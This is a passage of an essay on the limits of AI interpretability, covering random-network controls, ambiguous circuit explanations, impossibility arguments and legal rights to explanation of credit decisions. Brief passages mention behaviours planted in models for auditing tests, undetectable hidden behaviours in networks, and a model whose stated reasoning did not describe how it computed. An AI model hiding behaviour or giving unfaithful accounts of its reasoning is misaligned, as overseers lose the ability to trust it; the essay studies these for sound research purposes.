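In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models and on versions of them with random weights. For a sample of the features, a language model wrote an explanation from texts where the feature was active, then used it to predict where else the feature would be active. In the larger models, these predictions were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones. When the researchers replaced the input words with fresh random noise, the predictions were little better than chance.

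Even random weights respond differently to different words, so a feature in a random network that is active on a single word reflects something real in the text. An analyst would be wrong only to conclude that the network had *learned* it. Heap and colleagues found that features of the trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers, while those of the random networks did not. They claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones.

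Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse, using trained language models but keeping parts of the autoencoder random. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. When the researchers used the autoencoders' features to edit what the model knew, the partly random ones scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

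### One network, thousands of explanations

Even when a network has learned something, an analyst may find the wrong explanation of it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. It could check whether at least one input is 1 and whether they are not both 1, and require both conditions. Or it could check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and accept either.

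The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could test every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had on average about 536 consistent ways to assign logical steps to its neurons, which gave roughly 45,000 explanations in all. The researchers then searched the network for places where either of two specific algorithms might be running. They found another 159 explanations, covering both algorithms, and all of them passed a test that swapped activations between inputs. Most of the explanations contradict one another.

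The median number of explanations found by the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000 as the network's hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one. However, the number fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once, which gives some hope that language models might have fewer explanations, since they learn a great many tasks.

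Having many explanations is a different problem from having none. Each of the 45,000 is easy to understand, but the analyst has no way to choose among them. Méloux and colleagues point out that for some purposes she may not need to, because explanations that differ on the inner steps can be equally good for predicting or controlling the network. If two explanations both imply that an applicant should reduce her debts, she can accept either. But if one attributes her rejection to her debts and the other to her late payments, somebody has to find out which is right.

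### Fitting any algorithm to any network

To test whether a network runs a particular algorithm, an analyst needs a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps. Suppose she thinks the loan network first works out whether an applicant's debts exceed half their income. Her map has to specify which aspect of the activations represents the answer. She can then copy that aspect from the network's run on one application into its run on another and check whether the decision changes as the algorithm predicts.

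Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test can always succeed if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Under fairly mild assumptions, a perfect map exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task. The two most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output. A sufficiently complicated map can then do all the reasoning itself, by identifying the input from its activations, computing what the algorithm would answer, and producing activations that make the network give that answer.

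The researchers also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used unfinished sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". With a complicated map, a simple algorithm for this task perfectly matched Pythia models with random weights, even though these models couldn't do the task at all. With linear maps, which in effect only rotate the activations, the match was nearly perfect only for a fully trained model.

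An analyst can make fewer false finds by allowing only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody has yet found a large pretrained language model that uses a variable stored in a non-linear form. This is some support for the restriction, but researchers who mostly use linear maps would be unlikely to find such a case. Small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do store information in non-linear forms, so the restriction risks missing explanations that a more flexible map could reveal.

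Another reply is that the perfect map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, meaning it fits the known cases without capturing a general rule. Sutter and colleagues agree, and say the proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data. But in their experiments, the maps also worked on examples not used in training. A harder test would use examples of a different kind from those in training.

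*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on randomised versions of the network, a control that works with any method. If there are 20 randomised networks, the probability that the real one outscores them all by luck is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5 percent. This guards against explanations that fit a random network equally well, but researchers can't use it to choose between two explanations that both fit the trained network better than any random one.

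### What false finds do to a null result

The basic formula for a null result assumed that a search never reports a false explanation. Let *f* be the *false-find rate*, the chance that a search reports an explanation when no graspable one exists. Such a case now ends in a null result with probability 1 − *f*, so the probability, after a null result, that no graspable explanation exists becomes

*p*(1 − *f*) / (*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)).

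If 100 of 1,000 puzzling outputs again have no graspable explanation and *f* = 0.3, the search produces false explanations for 30 of them and returns null results for the other 70. With *d* = 0.95, it also returns null results for 45 of the 900 outputs that have an explanation. The probability that an output with a null result has no graspable explanation is then 70 / 115, or about 0.61, compared with 0.69 if there are no false finds.

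With *d* = 0.2, the search misses 720 of the 900, and a null result lowers the probability that no explanation exists from 0.10 to 70 / 790, or about 0.09. A null result is slightly more likely if an explanation exists (80 percent) than if none does (70 percent), so it is weak evidence against the claim that the output is unknowable. In general, a null result supports that claim only if *d* is greater than *f*.

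| False-find rate *f* | *d* = 0.2 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The formula still assumes that the search never gives a wrong explanation for an output that has a right one, but the XOR experiment suggests that it sometimes does. Suppose the weak search gives a wrong explanation for 30 percent of the 720 outputs whose right explanation it misses. Only 504 of them then end in null results, and the probability returns to 0.12, the same as with no false finds. But the search has now produced 180 right explanations and 246 wrong ones.

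Researchers can estimate *f* by counting how often a method reports a learned mechanism in networks with random weights. This is only a proxy, because a trained network whose decisions rest on thousands of accidental correlations may cause errors that a random network doesn't.

### From planted mechanisms to frontier models

A method that does well on controls may do much worse on the most capable models. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they planted each behaviour through narrow additional training, which earlier research found changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. A behaviour that emerges gradually during the main training may be more diffuse and harder to find. Their investigator also knew there was a planted behaviour to look for, while someone analysing a real model does not know whether there is anything to find.

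Large models also have far more places to search than the XOR network, where the researchers could check every circuit. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, note that researchers have no generally accepted way to decide which neurons matter for a given question. They therefore can't put a lower limit on the probability that they have examined the right ones.

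The success rates in *AuditBench* could be too low, since a more capable investigator with more time might find more. But planted controls have a more basic bias that cannot be removed, because somebody has to understand a mechanism before planting it. Nobody can plant an alien concept, or a mechanism that would take a team of researchers ten years to understand. The measured detection probability therefore probably overstates the chance of finding a much harder explanation that people could still grasp. When a method with an excellent record on controls fails on a frontier model, it may have failed because the explanation is harder than any that were planted.

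## What mathematics proves about the limits of explanation

If someone proved that no human could understand any explanation of an AI system's reasoning, nobody would need to search for one or estimate how often searches fail. Several writers claim to have roughly this kind of proof. Most of them start from theorems about how short a description can be, what a set of axioms can prove, or how long a search can take. The problem is in how they get from the theorem to a claim about understanding.

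### The complexity gap theorem

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object or function is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because the program has to contain the record. Switching to another general-purpose programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages.

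Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses this measure to define how well anyone could explain a model. He treats the model *f* as a function from inputs to outputs, and an explanation *g* as another function that approximates it. If *K*(*g*) is the complexity of *g*, and *E*(*f*, *g*) is the disagreement between the two functions, his explanation error function is

ε(*k*) = min { *E*(*f*, *g*) : *K*(*g*) ≤ *k* }.

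ε(*k*) is the smallest error that any explanation of at most *k* bits can achieve. If the best program of up to 1,000 bits gives a different answer from the bank's network for 3 percent of applicants, then ε(1,000) is 0.03.

Rao's complexity gap theorem states that if *g* is simpler than *f* by more than a certain constant, the two must differ on at least one input. To prove this, suppose *g* gave the same output as *f* on every input. Then the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*, so *K*(*f*) could not be greater than *K*(*g*), which contradicts the assumption that *g* is simpler.

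The theorem is correct, but it applies only to programs that reproduce a network's outputs exactly. Suppose the bank's network refuses everyone whose debts exceed half their income, apart from 1,000 arbitrary exceptions among a trillion possible applications. A program that matches the network exactly needs tens of thousands of extra bits to list the exceptions. The simple rule without that list is wrong about only those 1,000 applications, which is consistent with the theorem.

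A shorter explanation can even have zero average error if some inputs never occur. Rao says this is impossible, but his argument doesn't hold in that case. For example, the network may behave strangely for an applicant aged 400, but an explanation can ignore such applicants without adding to its average error, because there are none.

The theorem also doesn't imply that an explanation must be as long as the list of weights. Nanda and colleagues' network had many thousands of weights, but a very short program can also add two numbers modulo 113. That program isn't a faithful explanation of the network, because it leaves out the rotations. The theorem has no bearing on whether an explanation describes the right steps.

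Rao treats Kolmogorov complexity as the least mental effort needed to understand a function. That assumption is doubtful, because a telephone directory is long but easy to understand, and a program of a few lines can be hard even for an expert to follow.

Rao also argues that the length of an explanation of a smooth function grows exponentially with the number of facts in the input. His method divides the space of inputs into small cubes and records one output for each. With twenty facts and ten divisions per fact, that makes 10²⁰ cubes. An explanation of this length is always enough, but many smooth functions need far less. Rao claims a lower bound for every smooth function too, but it is false for a network that gives every applicant the same score, because one number explains that network perfectly.

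### Most functions have no short description

Counting shows that few functions have short descriptions. A function that takes 10 bits and returns 1 bit has 1,024 possible inputs, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions. There are only 2⁹⁰¹ − 1 programs of 900 bits or fewer. Even if each computed a different function, they would cover fewer than one in 10³⁷ of the functions. Nearly all of these functions therefore need a description longer than 900 bits, which is almost as long as the 1,024-bit list of their answers.

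Rao proves that, for a function chosen at random, any explanation up to about 18 percent as long as the full list of answers will almost certainly get at least a quarter of the inputs wrong. Random functions are therefore hard to explain, even approximately. Rao also makes the stronger claim that this holds for any explanation noticeably shorter than the list, but that can't be right. A program roughly 60 percent as long as the list could store the first 614 of the 1,024 answers and reply 0 to the other 410 inputs. It would get about half of those right by luck, so it would be wrong about only 20 percent of all inputs.

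A trained network differs from a function drawn at random from all possible functions. Seeing a random function's answers to 1,000 of its 1,024 possible inputs does not help anyone predict the other 24. But a network that predicts defaults among new applicants better than chance must have learned some pattern that holds for both past and new applicants.

Networks are also far too small to compute a typical function. Suppose a loan application consists of 100 yes-or-no answers. There are about 10³⁰ possible applications, so a typical function that approves or rejects each one takes about 10³⁰ bits to describe. The function computed by a network with a billion 16-bit weights takes at most about 16 billion bits to describe, plus a short program to run the network. Every network that anyone could build therefore computes one of the tiny minority of functions with a relatively short description.

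Sixteen billion bits is still too much for anyone to read. Some of them may record accidents of training that have no shorter description. An explanation could perhaps omit these without losing much, but the counting argument doesn't settle that.

### Chaitin's theorem

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that any formal system, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules for proving things, has a limit *L* if it proves only true statements. The system cannot prove that any particular object has a Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest description, greater than *L*. So although most functions have no short description, the system cannot prove that a particular network computes a function whose shortest description is longer than *L*.

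To see why, imagine a program that generates every possible proof in the system, one after another. When it finds a proof that some particular object has a complexity greater than *L*, it prints that object and stops. Suppose *L* is one million, which takes 20 bits to write down, and the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits. If the program stopped, 10,020 bits would be enough to print an object that was proved to need more than a million. This is a contradiction, so the program never stops, and the system contains no such proof.

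A program that checks proofs in ordinary mathematics easily fits into a megabyte, while the weights of a large network take up gigabytes. So nobody could use ordinary mathematics to prove that a network's behaviour has no description shorter than, say, a gigabyte, even if that is true. A stronger set of axioms raises the limit on the description lengths that can be proved necessary, but doesn't remove it.

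This is a serious obstacle to proving that a network is unknowable because it has no short description of any kind. A single short description would refute the claim. But the lack of a proof isn't evidence that a short description exists, because most very long strings don't have one, and nobody can prove this about any particular string.

Chaitin's theorem applies only when every possible program counts as a description. Mathematicians can often prove that no short description exists in a more restricted language. One such language is the decision tree, which checks one bit at a time, branches on its value, and ends each path at a "leaf" that contains the output.

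The *parity* of 20 bits is whether an odd number of them are 1. If a decision tree that reads one bit per question has a path with fewer than 20 questions, that path leaves at least one bit unread. Flipping that bit changes the parity but leads to the same leaf, so the tree is wrong in one of the two cases. A correct tree must therefore read all 20 bits on every path, which takes 2²⁰ leaves, or 1,048,576. The English sentence "Answer yes if an odd number of the bits are 1" states the same rule.

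A smaller tree, with 1,000 leaves, gets the parity right for at most 50.05 percent of inputs, hardly better than tossing a coin. If the bank's network used a parity rule and the analyst's software could produce only small decision trees, the software's explanations would look like guesses, and she might conclude that the decisions had no pattern.

These proofs can show that something is unknowable to someone limited to a stated set of tools, such as trees with 1,000 leaves, but not that it is unknowable to people, who can also use English and mathematics.

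### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even if a short explanation exists, finding it may take too long. Suppose the analyst wants the smallest group of neurons that would by itself make the system refuse the application. A network of only 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ possible groups. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines which searches of this kind can be done much faster than by trying every possibility.

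They studied multi-layer perceptrons, which are layered networks like the bank's. A method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give fast methods for a huge family of other problems. Most computer scientists believe no NP-hard problem has a fast method. A problem is *NP-complete* if it is NP-hard and a proposed answer can be checked quickly.

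| What the analyst wants to find | Difficulty |
| --- | --- |
| A circuit, no larger than a given size, that reproduces the output for one input | NP-complete |
| The same, but for every possible input | Believed to be harder still |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output for one input | NP-complete |
| A small set of activations that, copied from one run, produces that run's output in several others | NP-complete |
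| The number of circuits that reproduce the output for one input | At least as hard as any NP-complete problem |
| A circuit that reproduces the output for one input, plus one neuron it cannot do without | Fast |
| Neurons that respond to one given set of inputs and not to another | Fast |

Accepting a circuit that is close to the smallest possible doesn't make the first problem easy, and neither does using a network with few layers.

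The fast search for a circuit works by repeated halving. The analyst lines up the neurons in any order. With no neurons the circuit fails, and with all of them it works, so if they were added one at a time, at some point a single neuron must turn failure into success. She tests the circuit with the first half of the line to find out which half contains such a point, then keeps halving that section until she reaches a single neuron. With 1,000 neurons, this takes about ten tests. She ends up with a working circuit and one neuron it needs, but the circuit may also contain hundreds it doesn't need.

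Adolfi and colleagues suggest that many existing tools find circuits of this weaker kind. This would help explain why researchers often report circuits that are larger than necessary or that fail on new inputs.

The hardness results concern methods that must work on every possible network, including networks designed to be difficult. They don't show that any particular network is difficult. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks may have structure that makes the search easier, though they think the evidence so far is against it. They also point out that the NP-complete problems can be translated into a standard logic puzzle, which existing solvers often handle well in practice.

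A circuit that is hard to find is not necessarily hard to understand. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the solution in a minute. At most, hardness supports the claim that an explanation would take too much computation to find in practice, and gives a reason to expect searches to miss explanations that exist.

Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, someone can hide behaviour in certain kinds of network so that no feasible inspection would reveal it. The person who planted the behaviour could still explain it easily.

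### What researchers could guarantee in 2026

Explaining a decision can be hard even when people can read the system that made it. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study sets of facts that are enough to settle a decision. For example, an applicant's debts and late payments might make a refusal at least 95 percent likely, whatever else is on her form. They cite an earlier proof that finding such a set for one decision, with no superfluous facts, is NP-hard even for a decision tree, the standard example of a model that people can read.

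Researchers have also found a version of the problem that is easy to solve for any model that runs quickly, including a neural network. The analyst looks for facts that settle the decision 95 percent of the time on average, over a fixed set of past applications, rather than facts that explain one refusal. She starts with every fact on the form and keeps dropping the one that matters least, until dropping any other would take the average below 95 percent. No smaller set of the remaining facts would reach 95 percent.

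This works because knowing another fact never makes decisions harder to predict on average. For a single applicant, however, it can. High debts might make her refusal 95 percent likely, while high debts and high income together make it only 60 percent likely. The same procedure can then stop too soon and keep unnecessary facts. But the average version is less useful to her because it shows what usually settles a decision rather than what settled hers.

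In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) obtained guarantees about circuits of neurons or image filters that they found inside small image-recognition networks. Circuits are usually tested on sample images. Hadad and colleagues instead connected a copy of the circuit and the full network to the same input. A verification program then had to prove that the two outputs never differed by more than a set amount, however the image changed within stated limits.

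The table compares circuits from the two approaches. A circuit counts as reliable if it stays close to the full network across the whole range of changes.

| Images | Reliable circuits, usual approach | Reliable circuits, with proof | Average time, usual approach | Average time, with proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 100% | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes |
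| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 100% | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 100% | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 100% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

The 100 percent follows from the method, which removes a component only if the verifier can prove that the circuit still works without it. The circuits with proofs were 2 to 26 percent larger on average.

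A circuit found by removing one component at a time isn't always as small as possible. In a toy example from Hadad and colleagues, three components carry the bits *y*, *x* and *x*, and the output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of *x* cancel out, so the output is always *y*. Removing both copies leaves a smaller circuit that works, but the search never finds it because removing either copy alone breaks the circuit.

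In some cases, Hadad and colleagues could prove that no smaller circuit would work. Adolfi and colleagues showed that this problem is intractable in general, but it was solvable for some small trained networks. Verification programs cannot yet handle the most capable models. The guarantee also covers only a circuit's outputs, so someone still has to work out what its parts do.

### Having to run a computation to learn its result

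A process is *computationally irreducible* if the quickest way to learn its result is to run it step by step. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, connects the core phenomena of machine learning with computational irreducibility. According to Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Wolfram argues that machine learning would lose access to the power of irreducible processes if people required it to be understandable.

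People can understand a process completely and still have to run it to learn its result. A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, and changing one letter scrambles the entire fingerprint. The designers of the standard hash functions have published every step, and specialists understand what each step is for, but nobody knows how to predict a file's fingerprint without running the function.

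This example gives only limited grounds for optimism. If someone asks why a fingerprint begins with a 7, the only answer is the calculation itself. If the bank's refusals were like that, the bank could understand its network perfectly and still have no reason to give the applicant.

However, a network that worked like a hash function would be useless for lending, because a hash function gives similar files unrelated fingerprints. To forecast defaults among new applicants, a network must treat many similar applicants in similar ways. An explanation could describe that regularity even if some of the steps behind it cannot be shortened.

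A summary of Wolfram's essay on his company's website suggests that the field may never have a simple unifying theory. He may be right, but people can explain particular decisions without one, just as doctors can explain many illnesses without a simple unifying theory of medicine.

### Yampolskiy's two impossibility claims

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, makes two related claims. *Unexplainability* means that, for certain decisions, no explanation can be both 100 percent accurate and comprehensible. *Incomprehensibility* means that, for certain decisions, no human can completely understand any 100 percent accurate explanation. He is mainly concerned with superintelligent systems in unrestricted domains, and accepts that people can explain simple systems such as a tic-tac-toe program.

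His example is a network that decides on mortgages using 100 facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists all 100 facts and the network's weights would be useless to the applicant. He says an explanation that names only the two most important facts would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and the decision could have been different without them.

That depends on the decision. Suppose the network refuses anyone whose total score is below zero. Her debts and late payments take 90 points off, and the other 98 facts can add at most 80. She would be refused whatever those facts were, so naming the two is a short and completely accurate answer to her question. Other decisions may depend on the balance of all 100 facts. Yampolskiy would still need to show that those decisions have no useful explanation, and demanding 100 percent accuracy isn't enough to show that.

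He then compares explanation with lossless compression. Any decision, together with the model and data behind it, can be written as a whole number, and some whole numbers have no shorter description. This repeats the counting argument, which doesn't show that the number for any particular decision is incompressible. An explanation also doesn't have to let anyone reconstruct the entire model.

Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that if a consistent formal system can do basic arithmetic and a computer could list its axioms, then some true statements about numbers cannot be proved in it. Yampolskiy matches AI decisions with mathematical conjectures and explanations with proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He adds that the matching need not preserve the meaning of a decision.

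That concession defeats the argument. If the meaning doesn't matter, someone could just as well match the bank's first decision with 1 + 1 = 2, the second with 2 + 1 = 3, and so on. All of these equations have proofs, so by the same reasoning every decision would have an explanation. Anyone can also prove that the network refuses a particular application by writing out the finite calculation that leads to the refusal. Such a proof explains little, but it shows that Gödel's theorem is not the obstacle to explaining the decision.

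Part of the problem is that Yampolskiy treats an ideal explanation as a proof that the decision was correct. A proof that giving up the queen forces checkmate in twelve moves might justify a chess program's move, but it wouldn't show why the program chose it.

His most plausible argument is that some ideas may need more intelligence than any human has. He says people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion. He also points out that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so it can't fully understand a mind with many more. This is true if full understanding means keeping track of every state. But programmers understand how a sorting program works even though it can handle lists far longer than anyone could memorise.

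Yampolskiy compares people with simple automata that cannot recognise some patterns that more powerful machines can. He then grants that, given infinite time, people belong in the same class as those machines. This leaves a claim about what people can do in practice, which may well be true of some future systems, but he does not prove it.

He mentions that anyone can convert a neural network into an enormous decision tree of "if" statements that people could read but not understand. The parity example shows why people's failure to understand the tree is poor evidence that nobody could understand the system.

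### Cheng's argument from expert systems

The idea that a network can be turned into rules causes trouble for an argument by Cheng about large language models (LLMs). His target is *complete* explanation, and he argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose that someone could fully explain an LLM.
2. Then a set of human-readable rules would describe its behaviour on all inputs.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an *expert system*, a program that applies rules written down by people.
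4. History has shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than LLMs.
5. So no such set of rules can cover everything an LLM can do, which contradicts the supposition.

Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities of LLMs are exactly the ones that nobody can fully explain.

The fourth step is true of the expert systems people have built, mostly by interviewing specialists and writing down what they said. The fifth step requires the fourth to be true of every possible set of rules. Forty years of disappointing expert systems can't establish that, because their builders tried only a tiny fraction of the possible rules and had no trained language model to examine.

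The stronger premise is also false. A list of an LLM's weights, with instructions for multiplying and adding them, is a set of explicit rules that can do everything the LLM can. If Cheng replied that such a list doesn't count as human-readable because nobody would understand it, he would have to show that no other equivalent set of rules is understandable, which is the conclusion he was trying to prove.

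Cheng argues that expert systems faced a structural obstacle, in reply to the objection that they failed only because there were too many rules to write down. He thinks separate "if–then" rules can never capture quantities that vary continuously and depend on one another. His example is Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese parable. The best angle for Ding's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he used, which in turn depends on the angle of his wrist.

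An LLM runs on a digital computer, which stores every weight and activation with a finite number of digits and changes them by explicit rules. Discrete rules can therefore describe its workings, so something else must make LLMs hard to understand. Even a continuous process can sometimes be described briefly. Skilled butchers probably can't put everything they know into words, but the planets pull on one another continuously, and Newton described their motion with a short law.

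Cheng also argues that machines cannot help explain an LLM. He says that an LLM cannot explain itself, because Gödel showed that a sufficiently complex system cannot fully describe itself from within. But Gödel's theorem is about which statements a system can prove, and programmers have long known how to write programs that print their own complete code. Cheng adds that if a larger system explained the LLM, somebody would then have to explain the larger system. But people can test the larger system's explanation by altering the LLM and watching what happens, without knowing how the larger system works.

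The network that adds modulo 113 is a small counterexample to Cheng's conclusion. Its valuable ability was adding pairs it had never seen, and the rotations explain that ability almost completely. The network is much simpler than an LLM, so it doesn't show that people could explain an LLM in the same way. Cheng thinks interpretability researchers should aim for partial, local explanations, and his argument doesn't rule those out.

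## Whether the law accepts complexity as a reason not to explain

When a bank tells a refused applicant that its algorithm is too complex to explain, European Union law still makes the bank responsible for finding an explanation. United States law does the same for credit decisions, although the regulator has withdrawn its clearest statement on the matter.

### A refused phone contract

The leading European case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit ratings, that she was not creditworthy enough.

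The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. When the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information, the company went to court. It argued that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had already given her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

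In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had broken the law and should have told CK how it arrived at her score, or at least properly justified its inability to do so. The company told her nothing more, and Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough.

CK challenged the council's decision in the Vienna Administrative Court, which asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the personal data it had used, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check hers. She had good reason to check, because the score the company had sent her indicated very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal treated her as a bad risk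 for payments of €10 a month.

The list suggests a fairly ordinary calculation. Dun & Bradstreet argued in its defence that its method was secret, not that nobody could understand it.

### What the Court required

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR entitled CK to know. The Court answered that she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It reasoned that the purpose of this right is to help people contest decisions that a machine makes alone, as the GDPR allows, and that they can't do so effectively without understanding the reasons.

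The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be a concise and intelligible enough explanation. By that standard, the bank could not satisfy its applicant by sending her every multiplication its network performed.

The Court also held that the complexity of the operations does not relieve a company of its duty to explain. Advocate General Richard de la Tour, who advised the Court of Justice of the European Union on the case, quoted the line "complexity is no excuse" from official guidelines. He thought the company should describe its method, its criteria and their weights, but did not have to disclose an algorithm that only specialists could follow.

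The Court suggested that the Vienna court might find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. The bank could do this for its own network without interpreting the weights. Suppose the applicant has an income of €40,000, debts of €24,000 and three late payments. The bank runs her application again with debts of €19,000, and the network approves it. It then restores the debts and removes the late payments, and the network still refuses. The bank can truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with €5,000 less debt, and that removing the late payments alone would not have changed the decision.

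This is better evidence than a rule that fits past decisions, because the bank has varied the debts and the late payments separately. It still can't distinguish between two mechanisms that always give the same outputs, as many of the circuits for XOR do. But the applicant can dispute the decision or reduce her debts without knowing which of those mechanisms the network uses.

If several changes, such as a higher income or a longer time at her address, would each have changed the result, the method lets the bank report only the one that makes it look most reasonable. If the decision rests on accidental correlations, the reruns may show something absurd, such as that she would have been approved if her street had a shorter name. That result would embarrass the bank but be very useful to someone contesting the refusal.

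CK also needed to know whether the explanation was true. Richard de la Tour proposed that she should be able to verify a causal link between the company's method and its result. The Court's final ruling doesn't repeat that test, but its words "actually applied" rule out an invented account. If the Vienna court finds that the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one CK received, Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached the real one. The national court decides the dispute, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

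A bank that replaced its network with a language model and copied the model's stated reasons into its letters would have difficulty meeting the same requirement. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the one was short and clear, but it did not describe how the model had added the numbers.

### Secrecy and complexity need different remedies

The Court held that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. It also held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

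This procedure works for secrecy because a judge can read a secret formula, with an expert's help if necessary. It would do little about complexity, because a judge given a billion weights would understand the refusal no better than the applicant does. The remedy for complexity is to make the company produce something that people can understand.

A company that prefers to keep its method private may find it convenient to call the method too complex to explain. Giving an independent expert full access in confidence is one way to test that claim. If the expert can explain the decision, the problem was secrecy or a lack of effort. If the expert fails, the decision is still unexplained, and how much can be concluded from the failure depends on how thorough the search was.

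### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the consolidated text of July 2026, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness. It doesn't cover the list's critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

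Other EU laws, or national laws that comply with EU law, can restrict the Article 86 right to an explanation. The right also applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so AlgoSoc, a research programme, concludes that it matters only when the GDPR gives no such right. The GDPR's right is aimed at decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so Article 86 should be most useful when a person plays a real part in the decision, for example when a loan officer weighs the network's score against other evidence.

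BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European Consumer Organisation, argues that the standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* should also apply to Article 86, because both rights require "meaningful" information and exist to help people enforce other rights. The argument is plausible, but the judgment concerned only the GDPR, and BEUC campaigned for Article 86. BEUC also wants organisations that think they owe no explanation to say why within a short deadline.

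The Digital Omnibus amendments changed the timetable in 2026 but not the wording of Article 86. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that they postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so an applicant could argue that it has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the same chapter as the postponed duties, so she can probably rely on it with confidence only from December 2027.

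### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles an applicant who is refused credit to a statement of the specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender does not meet this requirement by saying that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score or of the lender's internal standards.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, American lenders must disclose the main factors that actually led them to refuse credit, but they don't have to explain how or why those factors counted against the applicant. The commentary gives the example of a scoring system that counts the age of an applicant's car. If that was a main reason for the refusal, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan.

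The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, applied this duty to AI in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It said that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if that leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own system is no defence.

That guidance is no longer in force. The CFPB withdrew it on 12 May 2025, according to the bureau's *Withdrawn Guidance*. It withdrew 67 documents that day, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists a 2023 circular on refusal notices among them.

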